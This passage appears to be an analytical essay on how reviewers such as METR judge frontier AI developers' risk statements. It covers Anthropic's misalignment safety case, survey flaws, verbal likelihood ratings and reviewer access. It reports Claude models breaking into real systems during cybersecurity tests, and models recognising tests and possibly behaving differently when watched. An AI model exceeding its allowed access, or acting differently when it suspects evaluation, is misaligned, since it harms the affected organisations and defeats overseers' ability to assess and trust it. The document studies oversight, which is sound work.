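The freeway ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human-driven cars and those cars crash more often on freeways than Waymo's do. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether this is the case, because they include no freeway comparison. The DMV limited the possible harm by letting Waymo continue its service on city streets.

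According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo stressed that the events at the closure involved no injuries or collisions, and said it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway trips in other states to "evaluate our performance". Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that before the ban Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, two of them in California. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that safety problems had interrupted the company's freeway service in California for the second time in 2026.

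The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. If its cars encountered 300 varied closures without entering any, Waymo could conclude by the rule of three that they enter fewer than about 1% of closures. That would hardly be enough, because a fleet that met 50 closures a day and entered 1% of them would drive into one every two days. To support a rate of less than one a year for that fleet, Waymo would need about 55,000 closures without an entry, most of them presumably simulated. It could reduce the number of encounters by routing cars away from announced road works, but the cars would still have to recognise unannounced closures.

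## How do outside reviewers treat risk statements about frontier AI models?

Waymo can calculate a crash rate by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars have driven, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate for a frontier AI model. People use one model for programming, legal questions, medical advice and research, and its error rate on one task reveals little about its error rate on another. The harm that worries assessors most, a catastrophe that the model causes or makes possible, has never happened, so they have no past cases from which to estimate its rate.

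Even when there are incidents to count, their rate depends heavily on what the analyst divides by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one per 47,000. After a fourth turned up, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes the rate one per 120 million. Neither rate is the probability of a catastrophe, and the second is about 2,500 times lower mostly because the larger search included hundreds of millions of records with no sign of internet access.

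Evaluators can measure some of a model's abilities. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

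These are performance figures with uncertainty attached. But to get from a time horizon to a risk, someone has to judge what a model with that ability would try to do and whether anyone would stop it. Developers mostly state that judgement in words.

### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, deals among other things with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The argument has the shape of a safety case, with eight main claims:

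| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5. Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
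| 6. Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities to do harm unnoticed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in every situation, while context-dependent misalignment would affect it only in certain ones.

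Claims 3 and 6 each describe a barrier to the harm, which requires both a pervasively misaligned model and a failure to contain it. Suppose two readers accept both claims and take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the model is pervasively misaligned. One reads "very unlikely" as 1 in 50 and gets a 0.8% chance that such a model exists and the safeguards would fail. The other reads it as 1 in 1,000 and gets 0.04%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20 even though they accept the same wording. The experiments with climate reports showed that readers easily misjudge such phrases, so a likelihood word needs its numerical range printed next to it.

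Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of reasoning, each of which it rates more weakly than the claim itself. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment (tests and investigations of the model's behaviour) each suggest that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the models' actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

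Weak reasons can together make a strong case if different things would make them wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that two of the four lines of reasoning have each rating. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for reasons that remove concerns independently would leave a doubt of 0.36%, which would justify "very unlikely". Their formula for reasons that all remove the same concerns would leave 20%. The truth is presumably in between, so a reviewer should ask what could defeat several lines at once. A model that recognises tests could do so, because experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests.

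Anthropic also lists four limitations of the argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The list is more useful than a general admission that the future is uncertain, because each limitation bears on a particular step of the argument. The possibility of sudden change, for example, weakens any inference from earlier models to the current one.

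### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents. In the September system card, the document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

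By that account, Anthropic raised the rating because it knew less than it had thought. That is a reasonable response, but it makes "low" ambiguous. The word could now mean a small risk that the company understands well, which would call for better safeguards, or a risk that is probably very low but for which the evidence is weaker, which would call for more investigation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales, and a developer could do the same.

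The fourth incident shows how fragile the February rating was. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model that Anthropic was about to rate very low risk. The company already had the transcripts, but its first search missed them. Staff found them in August only because they were collecting material to share with METR, which had not yet read any of it.

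Anthropic also changed a rating for chemical and biological weapons retroactively. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in a safeguard on contractor chats. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change to this gap. The earlier rating applied to models with working filters, but the models ran without them for part of their use. An assessor could have caught this by asking for proof that the filters were running, without estimating the danger.

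A reader may still trust a company after disclosures like these. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the new information alarming but became moderately more positive about Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least that bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them. His view was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

### METR's first two reviews

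METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk statements since October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". For each of the report's main claims, the reviewers judged separately whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

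A reviewer who judges a claim separately from the argument for it can accept the claim and reject the argument. In this first review, METR agreed with the overall conclusion and found the reasoning mostly adequate. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had since improved the report METR first received.

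One of the remaining disagreements concerned the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim might be true but not cover simple thoughts, such as noticing a test, that a model might never need to write down. It also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know which findings would overturn the conclusion.

The reviewers used their own likelihood words inconsistently. They agreed in one summary that the risk was "low" and in another that it was "very low". Nobody would have minded in 2025, but ten months later the difference between those two ratings was the main news in Anthropic's report.

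METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but this time it found significant issues with the reasoning for that conclusion. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Its two major objections were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

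METR also complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. Without that, a reader can't tell whether a handful of transcripts showing misbehaviour supports the conclusion or undermines it. The weld system's dutyholder, by comparison, had a 90% target that the test result could fall short of.

The reviewers wrote that they would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record was fair evidence about public use. But one of the four break-ins had happened in a test two months earlier without anyone noticing, so the absence of known incidents partly reflected how hard people had looked for them.

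### Sixteen answers

METR's May 2026 review is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a risk statement but rejecting the case for it. The review covered a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Rapid automated AI research might, for instance, produce much more capable models before anyone had learned to make them safe. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low".

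Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were no longer informative because models scored near the top of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

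The survey would have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 45% or at one in a million. METR concluded that, based on this question alone, the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Still, it noted that people may find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. Following up only the worrying answers could also bias the result, since nobody asked the other eleven whether their answers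 were too low.

One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." By METR's count, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. In the original version of the review, METR treated the miscount as a significant issue.

With so few people, one answer makes a difference. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and none of them thought the model met the threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share of all its researchers who thought so would be about 17%. If one of the 16 thought so, the bound would be about 26%. Neither figure is the probability that the model meets the threshold, because a majority of researchers can be wrong. METR had run randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and doubted that the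 researchers were well calibrated.

The wording may have influenced the answers too. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next risk level. A label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so any employee who read it knew what the company expected before answering.

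METR also found two gaps in the argument that no survey could have filled. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields because it assumed dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument for it. Second, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up, because progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction.

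The verdicts on three of the claims were as follows:

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't fully automate research in key fields, and isn't very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

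These come from an updated version of the review, in which METR rated the information "sufficient" only because it expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

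The outside evidence also affected the labels. METR reserves "critical" for an issue that would make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and it found none. But it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply enough. So the label "significant" reflects how much the flaws changed METR's view, and understates how much they weakened the written case. An assessor judging a safety case would do better to rate the document as it stands, then explain separately what else they know. Otherwise a weak case for a safe model gets a milder rating than it deserves, and the developer may use the same method again for a model that isn't safe.

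### The reviews of late 2026

METR's next statements were shorter. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own. Its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, and METR (2026) warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. A buyer who saw "evaluated by METR" in the system card could easily assume that METR had verified compliance. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

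Two teams at METR also reviewed parts of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report itself and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The outcome in May was the same.

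METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic in its November review of the automated-research section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had kept its rating at "low". According to SiliconANGLE, it wrote that the pace of progress had not doubled since before AI began to speed up the work, though it was less confident about this than it had been. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

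Two people can both call a risk "low" when one thinks the model is far from a warning level and the other thinks it may already have passed it. A threshold makes this disagreement visible. Once the developer has written down what would count as a warning, a reviewer can dispute whether it has happened, and the answer affects what the developer does next.

METR accepted the developer's overall rating in all five of these reviews of risk reports. One would expect this if the risk really was low each time, but also if METR would find it hard to reject a rating. These reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, just as testing a weld reader only on sound welds can't show that the reader finds defects. They do show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public and to disagree about a threshold.

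### Tests that the model recognises

A performance test is informative if the component behaves in service as it did in the test. Unlike a detector in a waste cart, a frontier model can often tell whether it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Reviewers call this evaluation awareness.

Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts from an automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

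Suppose an audit of 1,000 independent scenarios finds no dangerous act. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such acts is 0.3%. Suppose also that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 430 of the scenarios. If those 430 provide no evidence of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real, only the other 570 count, and the bound rises to about 0.5%.

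This seemingly modest correction assumes that the 570 scenarios resemble the other 430, which they may not. A scenario that offers the model an obvious chance to sabotage a safety project matters most for a claim about catastrophe, but it is probably easier to recognise than a routine coding job. The audit might therefore contain hundreds of informative results on routine work and almost none on sabotage.

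The doubt affects a probability judgement in the same way. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% probability that a model has a hidden, dangerous aim. If the assessment would catch 80% of such models and never flags a harmless one, a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. If the model recognises most of the tests and the assessment would catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 8%. If the model recognises all of them, the probability stays at 10%, however many tests it passes.

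A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the four break-ins, the models' instructions described a simulation, and the models attacked real systems. A model may behave worse when it thinks the consequences are not real, in which case tests would overstate the danger of its ordinary work. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reported how often test awareness occurs but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect. Evaluators could estimate the effect by running the same scenario in a version the model tends to recognise as a test and in a more realistic one, then reporting the rate of harmful behaviour in each. Until someone does that, auditors who report a clean result should also report the share of tests the model recognised, broken down by the kind of harm tested for.

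### What the European code of practice asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk".

Developers who sign the chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word, so a cell in a grid, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, is enough. They must also define tiers of risk in advance and explain why a model's place in those tiers makes its risk acceptable.

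The code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. In engineering, this means designing for more than the expected load, so a crane rated for ten tonnes might hold fifteen. The code's margin has to allow for doubt about the sources of the risk, such as abilities that users discover after release. It also has to allow for doubt about the assessment, since tests may fail to bring out what the model can do, and about whether the safeguards will work. One consideration in setting the margin is how accurate similar past assessments were. On that basis, Anthropic's failure to notice a break-in for seven months ought to widen the margin on its next statement.

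The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and it is hard to define one for a risk rating expressed in words. One option is to declare a risk one step higher than the best estimate, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it moved from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty. Another is to treat a model as dangerous once it reaches some fraction of the ability that would make it so. The second is easier to check, since an assessor can compare the model's measured ability with a stated threshold. But it needs tests hard enough to measure the model's full ability, and METR's tasks were already too easy to do this for Mythos 5.

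The code also requires developers to describe the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. METR asked for something similar in 2025, when it wanted to know which evidence was critical. This is probably the code's most useful requirement for assessors, because they can check a list of such conditions even when they can't check the overall risk.

### What reviewers may see and publish

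A review is worth little if the reviewer saw only what the developer chose to show, or if the developer could quietly stop its publication. METR's terms have varied a good deal:

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement | Approve or block the text |
| Four-company study, spring 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence became public |
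| Anthropic, May 2026 | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redact or veto |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access | Review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (misalignment) | The internal risk report only | Redact or veto |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (research speed-up) | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information |

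Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the four-company study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no editorial control over the report, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement.

A veto over publication does harm even if nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether other reviews were blocked, and a reviewer may soften a draft to get it published. In May, Anthropic reduced the first problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic redacted nothing in that review or the October one, and Jurkovic and colleagues add that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text.

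Redaction is harder to judge, because a developer can have good reasons for it. METR assesses redactions by their scope, stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement. In March it found five redactions in the public sabotage report. It thought the public lost little from them, though it would have labelled one differently and thought part of another could be released.

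In November, the reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more evidence than before, but Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to read it.

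With greater access, METR formed a better-informed opinion, but outsiders are less able to check it. Anyone could read about the "<50%" option in the May review and decide whether METR's objection was fair, but in the November review they have to trust METR's reading of ambiguous data. A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially one who had to write down a conclusion before seeing METR's.

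Two arrangements from late 2026 go further. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

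In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

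The point about authority seems stronger. METR's published criticism suggests that friendships haven't silenced it, but it can only publish an opinion and lacks a nuclear inspector's power to refuse permission to run a plant. When METR found the February evidence inadequate, Anthropic was free to keep both the rating and the model. Anthropic has compared the reviewers in its new arrangement to bank examiners, which is accurate about their access but not their power. An embedded reviewer can still be useful to a regulator or buyer who has the power to say no.

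### Numbers or words

Barrett and colleagues tried to put probabilities on a frontier safety case, but nobody should rely on the figures they produced, which is a reason to be wary of such estimates. A developer asked for the yearly probability of a catastrophe would have no past catastrophes to count, would be judging its own product, and would have a commercial reason to choose a small number. If it published a figure such as "1 in 100,000", the figure would look like a measurement, and people would anchor on it.

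As with the cart's bumper switch, even a small chance that the argument is wrong could add more risk than the stated figure. The developer would therefore also have to guess how likely the argument is to be wrong, perhaps because the model detected that it was being tested, and how high the risk would then be.

An author who writes "very low" still makes those guesses, but readers can't see whether the author meant 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. For a harm that could kill millions of people, that difference could decide whether the model should run. When Anthropic went from "very low" in February to "low" in August, readers couldn't tell whether its estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold. A regulator also can't compare two developers who both write "low", because they may mean very different levels of risk.

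METR objected to the word "unlikely" in the staff survey because the range printed next to it ran up to 50%. Without that range, the objection would have been much harder to make.

Rough numerical ranges seem better than words alone, provided that the people giving them explain their reasons and answer before seeing each other's estimates. Reviewers should give ranges in the same way, because METR could agree that a risk is "very low" while thinking it ten times higher than Anthropic does. Ranges for the probability of a catastrophe will be wide, and nobody will be able to score them afterwards, but they would still show where developer and reviewer differ.

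Assessors can score forecasts of events less severe than a catastrophe. In March, METR criticised the lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. A developer might publish 20 such predictions for its next model, each at 90% confidence, about tasks it will fail, thresholds it won't cross and incidents that won't occur within six months. About 18 should come true. If only 12 do, an assessor has reason to doubt the same team's claim that a catastrophe is "very unlikely".
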